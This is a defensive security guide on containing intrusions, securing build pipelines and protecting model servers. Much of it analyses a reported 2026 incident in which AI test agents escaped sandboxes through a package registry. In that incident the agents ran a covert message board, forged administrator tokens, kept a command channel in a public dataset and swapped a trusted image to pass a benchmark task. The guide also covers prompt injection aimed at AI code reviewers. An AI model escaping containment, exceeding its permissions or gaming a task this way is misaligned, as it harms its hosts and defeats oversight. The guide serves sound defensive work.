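Suppose an intruder has collected 20 credentials and can try each on ten systems, and only one of the 200 combinations works. At six minutes per attempt, one person would need about ten hours on average and up to 20, and might stop before finding it. Fifty agents dividing the list would finish in 24 minutes. At $1.10 per attempt, testing every combination would cost $220, whether one agent did it or fifty. A company that relied on intruders not bothering to search would lose most of its protection.

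The agents have to share what they find, or they will repeat one another's work. In July 2026, OpenAI's test agents did this through an improvised message board inside the company's package registry. Wijk and colleagues counted about 1,200 agents, which posted more than 70,000 messages and files there in five days. When one agent found the 14 leaked Hugging Face tokens, it posted them on the board for the others to use. In a talk quoted by Willison, OpenAI says agents moved quickly through its own infrastructure because they shared information this way and worked in parallel.

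Adding agents doesn't shorten a chain of steps in the same way, because no agent can search from the second system until one has reached it. With 200 agents, each step in the example takes six minutes, and adding another thousand wouldn't make it faster. A route with five such steps takes at least half an hour. An attacker can therefore offset extra leads by adding agents, but not extra steps. Half an hour is a short delay, though, and only removing an edge that every route needs will stop the search.

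Searching in parallel is also noisy. The agents' activity at OpenAI eventually overloaded the registry and took it out of service. Criminals may be better at limiting the noise, and they have started to use similar tools. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *ARTEX and Friends* (2026) describes recent, highly automated intrusions in which attackers used agent frameworks.

### Barriers that remove edges

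Network segmentation divides a network into zones and allows only listed connections between them. It stops an intruder from using a stolen credential on a system that the intruder has no route to. A Kubernetes cluster normally lets every pod connect to every other pod until an administrator adds rules, so Brackwater would have to add those rules itself. Segmentation fails if an intruder can use a credential to add a machine to a zone. The agents did this after taking over a customer's container on Modal, using Hugging Face's network key to connect the container to Hugging Face's private network.

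Outbound-traffic limits control which outside addresses a system can contact, which makes it harder for an intruder to send out stolen data, download tools or receive instructions. On 9 July, an agent gained full control of the virtual machine around its sandbox and tried to connect to the internet. OpenAI's outbound-traffic limits blocked the connection, but the agent then reached the internet by exploiting the registry, which had internet access.

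Admission rules can reject pods that ask for dangerous powers, such as access to all the files on their machine. This stops an intruder who is only allowed to create ordinary pods from using one to take over the machine. The rules are much weaker against a cluster administrator, who can usually change them. On 19 July, agents became administrators of an OpenAI cluster and created a pod with this kind of access, so a rule stored in that cluster might have delayed them only briefly. Some legitimate software, including many storage drivers, also needs these powers, and the company has to track each exemption as a possible route for an intruder.

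Containers on the same machine share its kernel, the core of the operating system, so a kernel flaw can let an intruder out of a container and onto the machine. Agents escaped a registry container this way on 19 July, using a flaw that was already public. A virtual machine gives each workload its own kernel, so an intruder needs a further flaw, usually a rarer one, to reach the machine underneath. After the incident, OpenAI required every workload in that research environment to run in a micro virtual machine, a small type that starts quickly. This is sensible protection for the machines, but it would not have kept the agents off the internet in July, because they reached it through a service that their sandboxes were allowed to contact.

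A separate administration plane puts the systems that change the network, start workloads and store secrets on their own accounts and connections, where ordinary workloads can't reach them. In OpenAI's account of 19 July, the agents reached these systems from a compromised cluster, obtaining tokens for the company's cloud secrets store, its cloud identity service and a build system. They read 956 secrets, including credentials for the sensors of OpenAI's security monitoring tool. They could also alter the barriers around them, and they created load balancers (which pass incoming traffic to servers) that could have exposed some internal systems to the internet.

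OpenAI has since added controls to prevent workloads from changing their own network boundaries. At Brackwater, the few engineers who administer the cluster would need a second account, and preferably a second laptop, to use a separate plane. The separation would fail if one of them logged in to that plane from an infected machine.

### How a shared service joins two isolated zones

OpenAI's registry undermined the sandboxes' isolation from the internet and from one another. The sandboxes had no direct route to either, but they could all reach the registry. The registry could reach the internet, and it kept files and directories that every sandbox could see. In May, an agent that needed a missing file left a note in the registry asking whether anyone had it, and the message board grew from that note. The board did not depend on a software flaw. According to Wijk and colleagues, agents could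 post to the July version with the permissions they needed for installing packages.

Two zones are isolated only if no path connects them, including paths through services they both use. A firewall can block every direct connection between two zones and still leave them connected through a shared registry, log collector, storage system or secrets store.

Horatau (2026), a security engineer, argues in *The Hugging Face Incident Is Not an AI Story* that OpenAI's setup was simply bad design. He points out that people who build modern sandboxes assume someone will eventually break out, so they add further defences and monitoring. He is right about the design, and OpenAI accepts in its new plan that supporting services must not become a way around the sandbox. But he slightly understates how difficult the hack was. The agents had to exploit previously unknown flaws to reach the internet through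 the registry, and they found a new one after OpenAI had closed the first route.

Giving each zone its own copy of a shared service removes the path between zones. Brackwater could run a small registry just for the workers, load it with approved packages from outside the zone, and block all its outbound connections. The workers would need read-only access to it. Engineers would wait longer for new packages, but the delay seems justified because the workers open files from strangers.

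### Persistence without an implant

Intruders have traditionally kept their access by installing an implant, a hidden program that survives restarts and contacts its operator. An implant is worth the risk of discovery if breaking in again would take weeks. An attacker has less reason to leave one running if it can return as cheaply as GPT-6.2 Astra took over the AI Security Institute's hardest test network. Notes on what worked the first time should make the second break-in even cheaper.

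Such an attacker needs a key that still works, an account nobody has noticed or a flaw nobody has patched. Patching flaws one by one may not keep up with new ones. According to ToolsLib, JFrog fixed the July flaws in version 7.161.15 of the self-managed Artifactory. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *JFrog security advisory (AV26-867)* (2026) warns of a later flaw that affects versions before 7.161.20 and cites reports that attackers were exploiting it. A company that installed the July update promptly still had this flaw at the end of August.

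Attack agents can send instructions through ordinary public services. At Hugging Face, agents left a script running on compromised workers and communicated with it through a public Hugging Face dataset. The script checked the dataset every five seconds for new commands and uploaded the results there. Agents that had never accessed a worker could use these results, and a separate evaluation run read four of them.

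Blocking that destination would have been awkward, since the workers existed to process Hugging Face datasets. Elastic, which sells security software, says the agents also moved among public text-sharing sites and request-capture services, so a list of known bad addresses would soon have been out of date. Limiting each worker to the dataset for its current job would have stayed effective longer, especially if the worker could write results only to a fixed internal address. Starting a fresh worker for every job would also have removed the script.

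An intruder can keep files outside the victim's systems. From 9 to 13 July, OpenAI's agents stored credentials and attack files in an account at another company, using a login that had leaked onto the internet. Rebuilding every server at OpenAI or Hugging Face would not have removed those copies, which become harmless only when the credentials in them stop working.

### The repeated compromise of OpenAI's registry

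OpenAI's agents gained administrator access to its registry three times in less than four weeks:

| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| 26 June | Used a flaw in token renewal to become administrators and created two spare accounts | |
| 29 June | Began running commands through plugins they had added | |
| 4 July | Overloaded the registry until it failed | |
| 5–6 July | | Took it offline, revoked the agents' credentials, rebuilt it and blocked the flawed functions |
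| 8 July | Reached the internet through the rebuilt registry and started a new message board | |
| 13 July | Used another flaw to run code, stole the signing key and forged an administrator token | |
| 19 July | Recovered the key from leftover files and forged a new administrator token | Received an alert and began stopping the tests |
| 20 July | | Removed 22 administrator accounts and disabled 311 repositories used for messages |

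In the clean-up of 5 and 6 July, OpenAI changed a password, removed the login that all the agents had shared, restricted the kinds of request they could make and reported the flaw to JFrog. The new limits seemed to work at first, because three attempts to fetch outside pages failed on 6 July. OpenAI resumed its cyber evaluations on 7 July, and an agent reached the public internet at six minutes past midnight.

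OpenAI had closed the route the agents had used but left the main connections in place. The sandboxes could still contact the registry, and the registry could still contact the internet. The agents also resumed the same kind of task, so they had the same reasons to look for a way out and needed only another flaw to find one.

The agents may have started with useful knowledge from training, because OpenAI had trained the internal model while the earlier message board and internet access were available. Deleting the messages could not remove anything the model had already learned from them. A company attacked from outside has a similar problem, since it can't delete the attacker's notes.

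The return on 19 July had a different cause. The signing key stolen on 13 July still worked because OpenAI had not yet discovered the theft. Agents running a different model in a separate test found the key, the material needed to decrypt it and code for forging tokens, all left over from the earlier intrusion in parts of the registry's cache that were open to anyone without a login. With these, the agents became administrators without finding a new flaw in the registry, and OpenAI notes that they did not need to maintain an implant.

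OpenAI eventually removed the registry from this research environment. That was disruptive, but it eliminated every path through the registry, including any that nobody had found.

### An order for eviction

An eviction succeeds when nothing the intruder still has leads back in. The order of the work matters because some of the intruder's abilities can undo the defender's progress, so the defender should remove those first:

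1. Cut the outbound routes, including those through shared services, and close any way in that the intruder has used.
2. Stop the affected workloads and whatever would restart them.
3. Replace the signing keys, then cancel tokens and change other credentials.
4. Rebuild the systems from sources that the intruder could not have altered.
5. Search for remnants before reconnecting, and keep searching afterwards.

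Defenders cut the outbound routes first because the intruder could otherwise copy each new secret as it is created. This also gives defenders time to save disks and memory as evidence. NHIMG, a publisher on machine identities, likewise advises isolating a compromised machine before any new login and, if the investigation requires it, preserving evidence before wiping the machine.

When an agent gets in, Brackwater should probably cut the connections first and investigate from the saved evidence. With human intruders, responders sometimes watch quietly so that they can find every foothold and remove them all together, because acting early can warn the intruder and leave some footholds in place. That is reasonable, but waiting is riskier when the intruder is fast. The agents at Hugging Face got from one worker to several clusters in less than 13 hours.

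Stopping a pod isn't enough if Kubernetes starts another one from the same image. OpenAI blocked its evaluation from launching. Code still running on a server can read the replacement keys when they arrive, so the workloads have to stop before the keys change.

Replacing signing keys comes before cancelling tokens, because an intruder who holds a signing key can forge a new token for any that the defender cancels. Suppose Brackwater cancels all tokens at 10:00 and replaces the signing key at 11:00. At 10:05 the intruder forges an administrator token, and at 10:10 uses it to create an account with its own password. The forged token stops working at 11:00 along with the old key, but the account doesn't, so the intruder still has a way in. If Brackwater had replaced the key first, the old tokens would have become useless as soon as every service stopped trusting the old key.

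The same rule applies to anything else that can create access, such as an administrator account or a key that enrols devices in the private network. Brackwater should remove these before removing the tokens and devices they can create. NHIMG advises revoking cloud tokens and SSH keys at the provider that accepts them as well as on the compromised machine, because the intruder may have copies.

Rebuilding a system removes altered software that a search might miss. It works only if the source is clean, so Brackwater can't safely rebuild from its registry if the intruder could write to it, or from a backup made during the intrusion. Before putting the rebuilt system online, Brackwater also has to close the original flaw and preferably remove an edge that the attack depended on. From 20 July, OpenAI responded more thoroughly than it had the first time. It started rebuilding the compromised cluster,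 its database and its storage, and initially denied all outbound access from workloads in that environment.

The search for remnants should cover spare accounts, enrolled devices, scheduled jobs, new network openings, and secrets saved in caches or on public sites. Brackwater should also try the old credentials itself to confirm that every service refuses them. Even a determined search can miss things. OpenAI believed it had shut down all workloads using the relevant family of models by 23 July, but found another version of the model still running on 29 July.

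### Why a partial clean-up fails

Removing nine of an intruder's ten ways back in may not reduce their access at all, because they need only one. OpenAI had to remove 22 administrator accounts from its registry. If responders had an independent 99% chance of spotting each one, they would have had about an 80% chance of finding them all (0.99²²). At 95% each, the chance would fall to about 32%. The real chances aren't independent, since a complete list of accounts would show all 22 together. Accounts are easier to find than the keys, tokens and copied files an intruder might have left in a dozen systems, because no single list covers all of those.

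Replacing every credential, as Hugging Face did, takes a lot of work, but the company doesn't have to know which ones the intruder copied. A more selective clean-up depends on complete logs, and an agent with administrator rights may have been able to alter them.

A full eviction can also take a company offline, and NHIMG warns that companies have to balance fast containment against keeping services running. Brackwater can reduce this disruption by separating its systems before an attack. Its workers, build jobs and model now share one cluster, so cutting the cluster off would stop the company from processing any insurer's claims. If the workers had their own cluster and identities, Brackwater could shut that cluster down within minutes of an alarm. Insurers would be unable to upload datasets for a few days but could still send documents to the model.

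## Build pipelines and package registries

An intruder who controls Brackwater's build pipeline doesn't need to break into its cluster, because the cluster runs whatever the pipeline publishes. The pipeline also handles a lot of material from outsiders, including proposed changes, public packages and other companies' tools. Most attacks on pipelines work by getting some of that material to run on a machine that holds a credential.

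### From a proposed change to a published package

Brackwater also publishes a small open-source library that insurers' programmers use to send it documents. Suppose a programmer at an insurer fixes a bug in the library and opens a pull request, which lets Brackwater review the proposed change before merging it. The pipeline tests the change immediately, before any engineer reads it.

Testing an outsider's proposed change means running their code, which is fairly safe if the machine holds nothing worth stealing. But GitHub Actions, GitHub's pipeline service, has a trigger called `pull_request_target` that runs a job with the repository's own privileges even when an outsider proposed the change. This is useful for tasks such as labelling pull requests. However, if the job also downloads and runs the proposed code, that code can use the repository's token.

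The pipeline then installs the library's dependencies, which are other people's packages that the library needs. To save time, the pipeline keeps them in a cache for later jobs. If a job that tests outsiders' changes can write to the cache that the release job reads, an outsider can leave an altered file there for the next release to use.

A third-party vulnerability scanner also checks the code, and needs only read access to it. If Brackwater runs the scanner in the job that holds the publishing token, anyone who compromises the scanner's vendor can publish packages as Brackwater. Once an engineer merges the change, the release job builds the package and uploads it to the registry.

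| Step | What comes from outside | Credential within reach | How to keep them apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test the change | The proposed code | Repository token | Test outsiders' code with no credentials |
| Install dependencies | Public packages, cached files | Whatever the job holds | Give releases their own cache |
| Scan the code | The scanner | Publishing token | Scan in a separate job |
| Publish | Everything the build used | Publishing token | Release the token only to the final upload job |
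| Deploy | The published image | Deployment tool's identity | Accept only images that engineers have approved |

Brackwater could make most of these changes in a day or two, but they wouldn't stop an engineer from merging malicious code that looks harmless.

### An agent that went looking for careless pipelines

Between 21 February and 2 March 2026, a GitHub account called hackerbot-claw attacked pipelines that ran outsiders' code with too many privileges. The account described itself as an autonomous security research agent running on Claude Opus 4.5 and asked for cryptocurrency donations. Sharma (2026), in *hackerbot-claw*, lists seven target repositories, including projects at Microsoft and Datadog, and five techniques for getting code to run. In one project, the attacker made six attempts over 18 hours. The first four failed, but on the last the attacker stole a token with write access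 to the project's code.

SC Media reports that the account claimed to have scanned 47,391 repositories. A person spending a minute on each would need about 790 hours, but an ordinary script could also have done the scanning.

Datadog, which sells monitoring software, published its own account. According to Hamsen, Serrania and Tafani-Dereeper, in *When an AI agent came knocking*, the attacker opened a pull request at 05:26:25 UTC on 27 February, and Datadog's pipeline ran the hidden command 17 seconds later. Datadog uses a language model to screen incoming changes, and the model's alert arrived 16 seconds after the command ran. The command failed, and 18 minutes later the attacker opened a second pull request. This time the command worked, and the attacker pushed a new branch to the repository.

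Datadog detected the attack about as fast as it could have, but the alert came too late to stop the first command and did not prevent the second, because the flaw was still there. Datadog merged a fix about 11 hours after the first attempt. The attacker could write to the repository but could not alter the main code or the releases, because Datadog had already set rules that required a pull request for any change to the main branch, restricted who could change release tags, and stopped pipelines from approving pull requests.

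The attack on Trivy, a vulnerability scanner made by Aqua Security, did far more harm. The attacker stole a personal access token and used it to change the repository directly, 19 minutes after the pipeline ran the hostile code. Sharma, citing Aqua's disclosure, reports that the attacker also used the token to make the repository private, delete years of releases and publish a suspicious extension for a code editor.

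It is unclear how much of this an AI did. In the security advisory *Active Exploitation of Weak GitHub Actions Configurations*, Robinson (2026) calls the campaign autonomous, while Datadog's engineers note that the attacker "claimed" to be an AI agent. The claim is plausible because the attacker adapted its technique to each pipeline and, at Datadog, wrote text meant to override particular defensive instructions the company had given its own AI tool. However, a person with a coding assistant could have done the same, and someone presumably set up the account and its donation address.

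The attacker also tried to manipulate AI reviewers into acting against their owners. In one project, it replaced the file that gives Claude Code its project instructions. Claude detected the manipulation both times and refused, and its permissions would have blocked the requested changes anyway. Those permissions are a more dependable protection than the model's refusal. Hamsen and colleagues cite an estimate that an attacker with 100 attempts has a 21.7% chance of manipulating Claude Opus 4.6, a model from early 2026.

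### From a security scanner to LiteLLM

LiteLLM is a gateway for sending requests to AI models, so a company like Brackwater might well use it. On 24 March 2026, someone published two malicious versions on PyPI, the public registry for Python packages. They searched each machine they ran on for environment variables, SSH keys, cloud credentials, Kubernetes tokens and database passwords, according to LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026). PyPI blocked the versions after about 40 minutes.

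Integrity360's *When security scanners become the weapon* traces the attack to hackerbot-claw. In this account, a group called TeamPCP used access left over from the February breach to release a credential-stealing version of Trivy on 19 March. LiteLLM ran Trivy in its pipeline without pinning the version, and the altered scanner stole LiteLLM's publishing token. GitLab's *Two LiteLLM versions published containing credential harvesting malware* (2026) also attributes the attack to a token exposed through Trivy. Korolevski and Polkovnychenko (2026), in *Popular litellm Python package is the latest victim*, trace the compromise of Trivy itself to a `pull_request_target` job.

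LiteLLM says only that it believes the compromise came through Trivy. If the full chain is right, an automated theft in February let a different attacker in three weeks later, and Aqua's first clean-up would be another partial eviction.

The attacker uploaded the packages directly to PyPI without changing LiteLLM's source code, so code review could not have caught them. People who used LiteLLM's official container image were safe because the image specified exact versions of its dependencies. LiteLLM apparently had not specified an exact version of the scanner in its own pipeline.

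Afterwards LiteLLM paused its releases, replaced its maintainers' credentials and compared 20 earlier versions on PyPI with the source code they were supposed to come from. All 20 matched. An outside firm, Veria Labs, reviewed the check, according to LiteLLM's *Security townhall updates*. This comparison is worth running routinely because it would also expose a malicious package uploaded without any change to the source code.

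### Worms that needed no AI

In September 2025, a worm called Shai-Hulud spread through npm, the main public registry for JavaScript packages, by copying itself from one victim to the next. According to CNCF TAG Security's *Shai-Hulud Self-Replicating Worm*, the malware searched an infected developer's machine for credentials and used them to publish infected versions of that developer's packages, which infected the machines of people who installed them. Help Net Security's *Self-replicating worm hits 180+ npm packages in (largely) automated supply chain attack* reports that the worm also made victims' private repositories public.

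CSA Singapore's *Ongoing Supply Chain Attack Involving npm Packages* (2025) reports more than 180 infected packages. CISA's *Widespread Supply Chain Compromise Impacting npm Ecosystem* (2025), published the same day, cites an analysis that counted over 500. The worm needed only a fixed script, because npm tokens are easy to recognise and work the same way for everyone.

On 11 May 2026, an attacker took six minutes to publish 84 malicious versions of 42 packages from TanStack, a family of web-development libraries, according to InfoQ's *TanStack Details Sophisticated npm Supply Chain Attack That Compromised 42 Packages* (2026). SLSA's *Mini Shai-Hulud* (2026), from the project behind a standard for secure builds, reports that the malware, a worm, spread to more than 170 packages, including some from the AI company Mistral.

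TanStack's pipeline had several of Brackwater's weak points in sequence. A job that measured the size of proposed changes ran an outsider's code with the repository's privileges. That code left altered files in a cache, and the release job later loaded them. Code in those files then read a short-lived identity token from the build machine's memory and used it to publish directly to npm.

| Attack | What carried it out | Use of AI |
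|---|---|---|
| Shai-Hulud, September 2025 | A self-copying script | None known |
| hackerbot-claw, February to March 2026 | An account describing itself as an AI agent | Probably chose and adapted the attacks |
| LiteLLM, March 2026 | Credential-stealing malware | None known, unless the theft at Trivy counts |
| TanStack, May 2026 | An attacker and a self-copying script | None known |
| OpenAI's registry, July 2026 | OpenAI's test agents | Carried out the attack |

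An agent could hardly have published TanStack's packages much faster than the script did. AI is more likely to help attackers get through pipelines that differ from one another, as hackerbot-claw did. A worm that included an agent could try an unfamiliar route whenever its usual one failed, which would make it much harder to contain.

### A trusted image replaced in OpenAI's registry

A registry that caches outside packages can spread a bad file widely, because it serves the cached copy to every system that requests it. From 9 July 2026, one of OpenAI's test agents tried to exploit this by replacing a trusted container image used for the CyberGym benchmark.

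Agents used a leaked login to put a substitute image in an account at an outside registry. One agent then sent OpenAI's own registry a request that the software interpreted one way when fetching the image and another way when choosing where to store it. As a result, the registry fetched the substitute image and stored it under the name of a trusted image. The agent wanted the target of its own test to start from this image so that it could run any command on the target and pass the task.

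OpenAI confirmed that the replacement worked but found no evidence that any other workload had downloaded or run the replacement image. A workload would have received that image only if it requested the trusted one from the cache, for example when a target started or restarted. Agents gained administrator rights over the same registry a few days later, so its records may be less reliable, but nothing else in OpenAI's account suggests that the image spread.

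OpenAI could have defeated the swap by requesting the image by its content hash, a short fingerprint calculated from the file. An image's name can be reassigned to another image, but the replacement would have had a different hash, so the machine would have rejected it. Fixing this one flaw does not guarantee that a company's cache is trustworthy. In August, JFrog (2026) recorded another potential integrity flaw in the package cache of the same product, Artifactory.

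### Why one shared registry login mattered

OpenAI had given many research workloads the same login to the registry. On 26 June, an agent used that login to obtain a genuine renewal token, then submitted the token together with a forged administrator token. The registry should have rejected the forgery because its signature was invalid, but it returned a valid administrator token.

The flaw was in the registry's software, but every workload with the shared login could reach it. Shared credentials are also hard to trace to one workload and disruptive to cancel. With a separate read-only credential for each workload, OpenAI could have identified the offending workload and cancelled only its credential.

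Separate credentials would not have been enough. OpenAI removed the shared login from new workloads in early July, but on 9 July agents obtained anonymous-access tokens valid for a year. They failed to use those tokens to gain administrator rights. On 13 July they gained these rights by getting the registry to fetch a malicious Ruby package and process its contents before checking that they were safe.

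A registry that reads outside packages is processing untrusted files, so Brackwater should trust it as little as its data-processing workers. Currently, everything in the cluster trusts what the registry serves. Brackwater could run one registry to fetch and inspect outside packages and another to store its own finished images. The two would share no credentials, and the first would be unable to write to the second.

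### A draft change at Hugging Face

On 13 July, the agents inside Hugging Face used a stolen key to alter a private code repository and open a draft pull request. The pipeline started automatically and ran a network beacon, a small request that shows an intruder that their code is running. The change was not merged, released or deployed to production.

The draft itself never put Hugging Face's users at risk. However, the build pipeline ran the agents' code before any merge, so requiring engineers to review changes before merging them would not have stopped the code from running. If the pipeline had held a publishing token, the agents could perhaps have used it while the change was still a draft. A pipeline that handles drafts should therefore have no credentials, even when the draft seems to come from a colleague.

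### Cleaner machines and shorter credentials

A single-use build machine is deleted after one job, along with any program an intruder left on it and any credentials the job left behind. TanStack's release jobs ran on single-use machines hosted by GitHub, but the attack still passed from one job to the next through the cache. Brackwater would need to give its releases a separate cache or, more safely, build them without one. Building without a cache is slower, but the delay matters little for a library that changes twice a month.

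Brackwater could also publish with workload identity instead of a stored permanent token. The registry would then accept only a short-lived token issued for the release job. With this setup at LiteLLM, the altered scanner would have had no publishing token to steal, provided it ran in a job that could not request a short-lived one.

TanStack published this way. The attacker's code ran inside the release job, took the identity token created for it, and published everything within six minutes. Linsley (2026) points out in *Postmortem* that the attacker stole no npm tokens and did not compromise the publishing workflow itself, which is true only in a narrow sense. Brackwater should build the package in one job that has no permission to publish, then pass the finished file to a second job that only uploads it. This would stop code hidden in the build from publishing arbitrary packages, though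 the second job could still upload a bad one.

### Choosing what to install and when

Brackwater can also list the exact content hash of every dependency and pipeline tool. Its builds would then reject any file that had changed since an engineer chose it, even if the name and version number were the same. This protects against an attacker who replaces a file in a registry cache or moves a familiar version tag to new code. However, if an engineer lists a malicious release, every later build will install it. The list also has to cover the dependencies of dependencies, and someone must update it or Brackwater will keep running code with old flaws.

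Waiting before adopting new releases gives other people time to find a problem. A one-day delay would have avoided the malicious LiteLLM versions, and probably TanStack's too, because an outside researcher spotted those within 20 minutes. But both were noisy thefts from popular packages. An attacker who hid the malicious behaviour for a month would outlast any reasonable delay, and a package with few users might have nobody checking it.

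Waiting to install new releases also delays security fixes. JFrog's *Fast Remediation Is the New Trust Model* (2026) argues that rapid fixes have become essential now that AI models are finding unknown flaws. Brackwater could wait a week before installing ordinary releases but install urgent security fixes the same day, once an engineer has confirmed the flaw with a source other than the package. This exception shouldn't be automatic, because an attacker might label a malicious release as a security fix.

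### Approving and repeating a build

If the registry requires a person to confirm each release, an attacker can't publish with a stolen pipeline token alone. TanStack's attacker averaged more than one release every five seconds, too fast for any maintainer to approve them with care. After Shai-Hulud, npm tightened its login rules for developers who publish from their own computers. The new rules helped against stolen developer tokens, but TanStack's malicious packages came from a pipeline, where no developer logs in.

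An engineer who approves a release usually sees a version number and a list of intended changes. A malicious file inside the package won't be on that list, so approval is good at stopping unexpected releases but poor at catching malicious files in expected ones. Engineers also become careless if they have to approve too many releases.

A reproducible build gives the approver something better to check, because repeating it from the same source produces a byte-for-byte identical file. Brackwater could build its library once in the pipeline and once on an isolated machine, then publish only if the content hashes match. A poisoned cache in the pipeline would change only the pipeline's file, so the hashes would differ.

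Getting two machines to produce identical builds can take a lot of work, because many builds include the current time or details of the machine in their output. The second machine must also get its dependencies independently. If both machines download the same malicious package, both will produce the same malicious result.

### What provenance proves

Provenance is a record of where and how a package was built. SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) is a standard for what this record should contain and how well the build system must protect it. The Sigstore service lets a pipeline sign the record using its short-lived identity, so nobody has to keep a permanent signing key. Anyone installing the package can check the signature and see which repository and pipeline produced it.

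TanStack's malicious packages had valid provenance because they came from the project's own pipeline. The records correctly identified the repository, release workflow and builder, and were indistinguishable from those on legitimate releases. An installer that required provenance from that pipeline would have accepted all 84 versions.

Suppose attackers go after Brackwater's library in three ways. One steals a publishing token and uploads a package from a laptop. The next poisons the cache used by Brackwater's release job. The last hides malicious code in a pull request that an engineer approves. An insurer checks each resulting package by looking for provenance from Brackwater's pipeline, then by comparing it with an independent rebuild:

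| How the malicious code got in | Provenance from Brackwater's pipeline | Matches an independent rebuild |
|---|---|---|
| Upload with a stolen token | No | No |
| Poisoned cache | Yes | No |
| Malicious change that Brackwater merged | Yes | Yes |

Requiring provenance would catch the upload from the laptop, which resembles the LiteLLM attack, if the insurer's software refuses packages without it. It also works against an impostor who registers a package with a similar name. It does not catch the poisoned cache, because the provenance record is accurate even though the build is corrupt. Only source code review has a chance of catching the merged change.

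At SLSA Build Level 2, which npm's built-in provenance reaches, a hosted service runs the build and signs the provenance record. Level 3 also requires the service to isolate builds, so that one build can't alter another's cache or reach the signing key. TanStack's build system did not isolate its builds well enough to qualify for Level 3, as SLSA points out, although some reports described its packages as Level 3.

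The SLSA project argues that a true Level 3 system would have prevented this attack. That seems right for the route through the cache, which the standard forbids. But Level 3 would not have prevented the first mistake, which was running an outsider's code with the repository's privileges. The project acknowledges that attackers can use that mistake to steal publishing credentials in other ways. On GitHub, developers currently reach Level 3 by using a shared workflow that they don't write themselves, so they have to trust whoever controls it.

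Brackwater can get a warning with less effort by setting an alert for any job that publishes a package and fails. Both TanStack jobs that published malicious packages failed because the tests found a problem, but the packages were already on npm by then. A healthy pipeline should never publish from a job that fails, so the alert would produce few false alarms. An attacker who knew about it could try to make the job finish normally.

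## Model endpoints, data-processing workers and model weights

An intruder who reaches a company's model-serving systems can run their own work on its graphics processors, read what its customers send, steal the keys its gateway holds, or copy the weights. Brackwater's gateway holds only the key to Brackwater's own model. Many gateways hold more keys because they pass requests to several outside AI providers and need a paid key for each. Microsoft (2026) describes three compromises of AI systems, including one involving the LiteLLM gateway, in which the intruders took secrets from the running program, collected data from its database and installed a cryptocurrency miner.

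Intruders mostly get in through endpoints that owners left open, flaws in the software that serves models, and model files or datasets that run code when a program opens them.

### Model servers open to the internet

Ollama, a popular program for running language models on one's own hardware, accepts requests only from its own machine by default. An owner can change one setting to use it from another computer, but Ollama has no login, so anyone on the internet may be able to use it too. Cornelißen (2026) notes in *Offene Ollama-Server tragen oft fremde Spuren* that strangers can also load, copy and create models on such a server.

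Counts of these open servers range from under 8,000 to about 300,000, the highest being an estimate by the security firm Cyera. The security company Rapid7 found 7,675 in a scan on 10 November 2026, according to Cornelißen, and LeakIX's *12,000 Ollama Instances Exposed* (2026) gives a higher figure for February. SentinelLABS's *Silent Brothers* counts 175,108 hosts that appeared at any time in 293 days, of which 36% appeared only once and about 23,000 were persistent. An attacker can probably choose from around ten or twenty thousand servers that will still be online the next day.

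Many of these endpoints belong to businesses. LeakIX found large numbers of them hosted at commercial cloud providers, some with more than 30 models loaded and some with privately tuned models that had taken months to train.

Rapid7 found traces of outside access on 4,209 of the 7,675 model servers it studied, or 54.8%. On 3,091 servers, somebody had left a model whose name looked like a marker, and 1,817 had loaded a model from a bare network address. At least 699 must have had both. The markers prove that a stranger could write to the server, but not that they took anything.

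Gateways have the same problem. The Hacker News' *Nearly 1 in 10 Exposed LiteLLM Gateways* (2026) reports that Wiz, a cloud security company owned by Google, found that 294 of 3,074 exposed LiteLLM gateways accepted the software's example administrator key. Zenity Labs explains that LiteLLM accepts any key unless its owner has set a master key, so some of the 294 may have had no protection. LiteLLM also accepts connections from any network by default, whereas an Ollama owner has to open the server deliberately.

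Paganini (2026) reports in *The AI Supply Chain Has a Security Problem* that the VPN company Mysterium found 36,769 exposed AI endpoints, only 2% of which had an HTTP login. Endpoints can authenticate users in other ways, so the share with no protection is probably well below 98%.

Setting a key doesn't always protect every route to the model. vLLM, a widely used inference server, loads a model and answers requests. Chaudary (2026), in *Self-Hosted LLM for Sensitive Data*, set a key on version 0.33.0 and sent the server a request without it. The server refused the request on its main route but answered it on another. He fixed this by putting a web server in front that passes on only listed routes. Brackwater should do the same, because this also blocks any route that a later version adds.

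### Flaws in inference servers and gateways

A company that keeps its endpoint behind a login still depends on the security of the serving software. In May 2026, Cyera disclosed a flaw in how Ollama loads model files. *Ollama Bleeding Llama and Windows Auto-Update RCE* (NewMaxx, 2026) explains that an outsider could use it to read the server's memory, including keys, system prompts and other users' conversations. Ollama had released the fix on 25 February, ten weeks before the disclosure. During that time, most owners had no reason to think the update was urgent, but an attacker could have found the flaw by comparing the old version with the new one.

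Other flaws only stop the service. *vLLM Patches Unauth Memory DoS in 0.25.0* (Ferris, 2026) describes one that let outsiders use up a vLLM server's memory without logging in.

The most serious recent flaws have been in gateways. *Off Guard* (Shriki, 2026) describes how Wiz got past a LiteLLM gateway's login and reached its cloud credentials. The part of LiteLLM that connects models to tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard, accepted a made-up token as a valid login. Hundreds of public gateways had this flaw. LiteLLM also lets administrators write their own content checks in code, and Wiz found that anyone with enough access to add a check could run code with full control of the gateway. Wiz found these flaws by having Claude Code search LiteLLM's source code for places where a user's input ends up being run as code, and an attacker could do that just as easily.

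Attackers are already targeting AI infrastructure. eSecurity Planet's *Wiz Finds Active LiteLLM and MCP Attacks Targeting AI Infrastructure* (2026) reports that intruders ran commands, stole credentials and mined cryptocurrency on Wiz's decoy servers.

### The trade in stolen model access

LLMjacking, the theft of access to someone else's language model through an open server or a stolen key, has become a business. *Operation Bizarre Bazaar* (Cohen and Fogel, 2026) recorded 35,000 attack sessions on decoys between December 2025 and January 2026, in a campaign that resold the access it found. Unit 42, the threat research team at Palo Alto Networks, describes resellers called transfer stations, which sell customers credits and forward their requests using a pool of real keys, many of them stolen. Okta's *Inside the underground market for AI access* (2026) reports discounts of 70% to 90%.

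Many of the buyers are developers who simply want cheap access. They also take a risk, because the reseller can read everything they send.

Thieves use stolen credentials quickly. Unit 42 has seen stolen keys appear in a transfer station within minutes. After another poisoned LiteLLM release in October 2026, attackers took about four and a half hours to start checking which AI models the stolen Amazon logins could use, according to *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users* (Martin, 2026).

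The table lists four losses reported by Okta and the consultancy KPMG. Unit 42 also describes a loss of nearly $1 million, which may be the first case in the table.

| Victim | Loss |
|---|---|
| An unnamed organisation | Nearly $1 million |
| An AI testing organisation | $600,000 in credits |
| A three-person team in Mexico | Over $82,000 in 48 hours |
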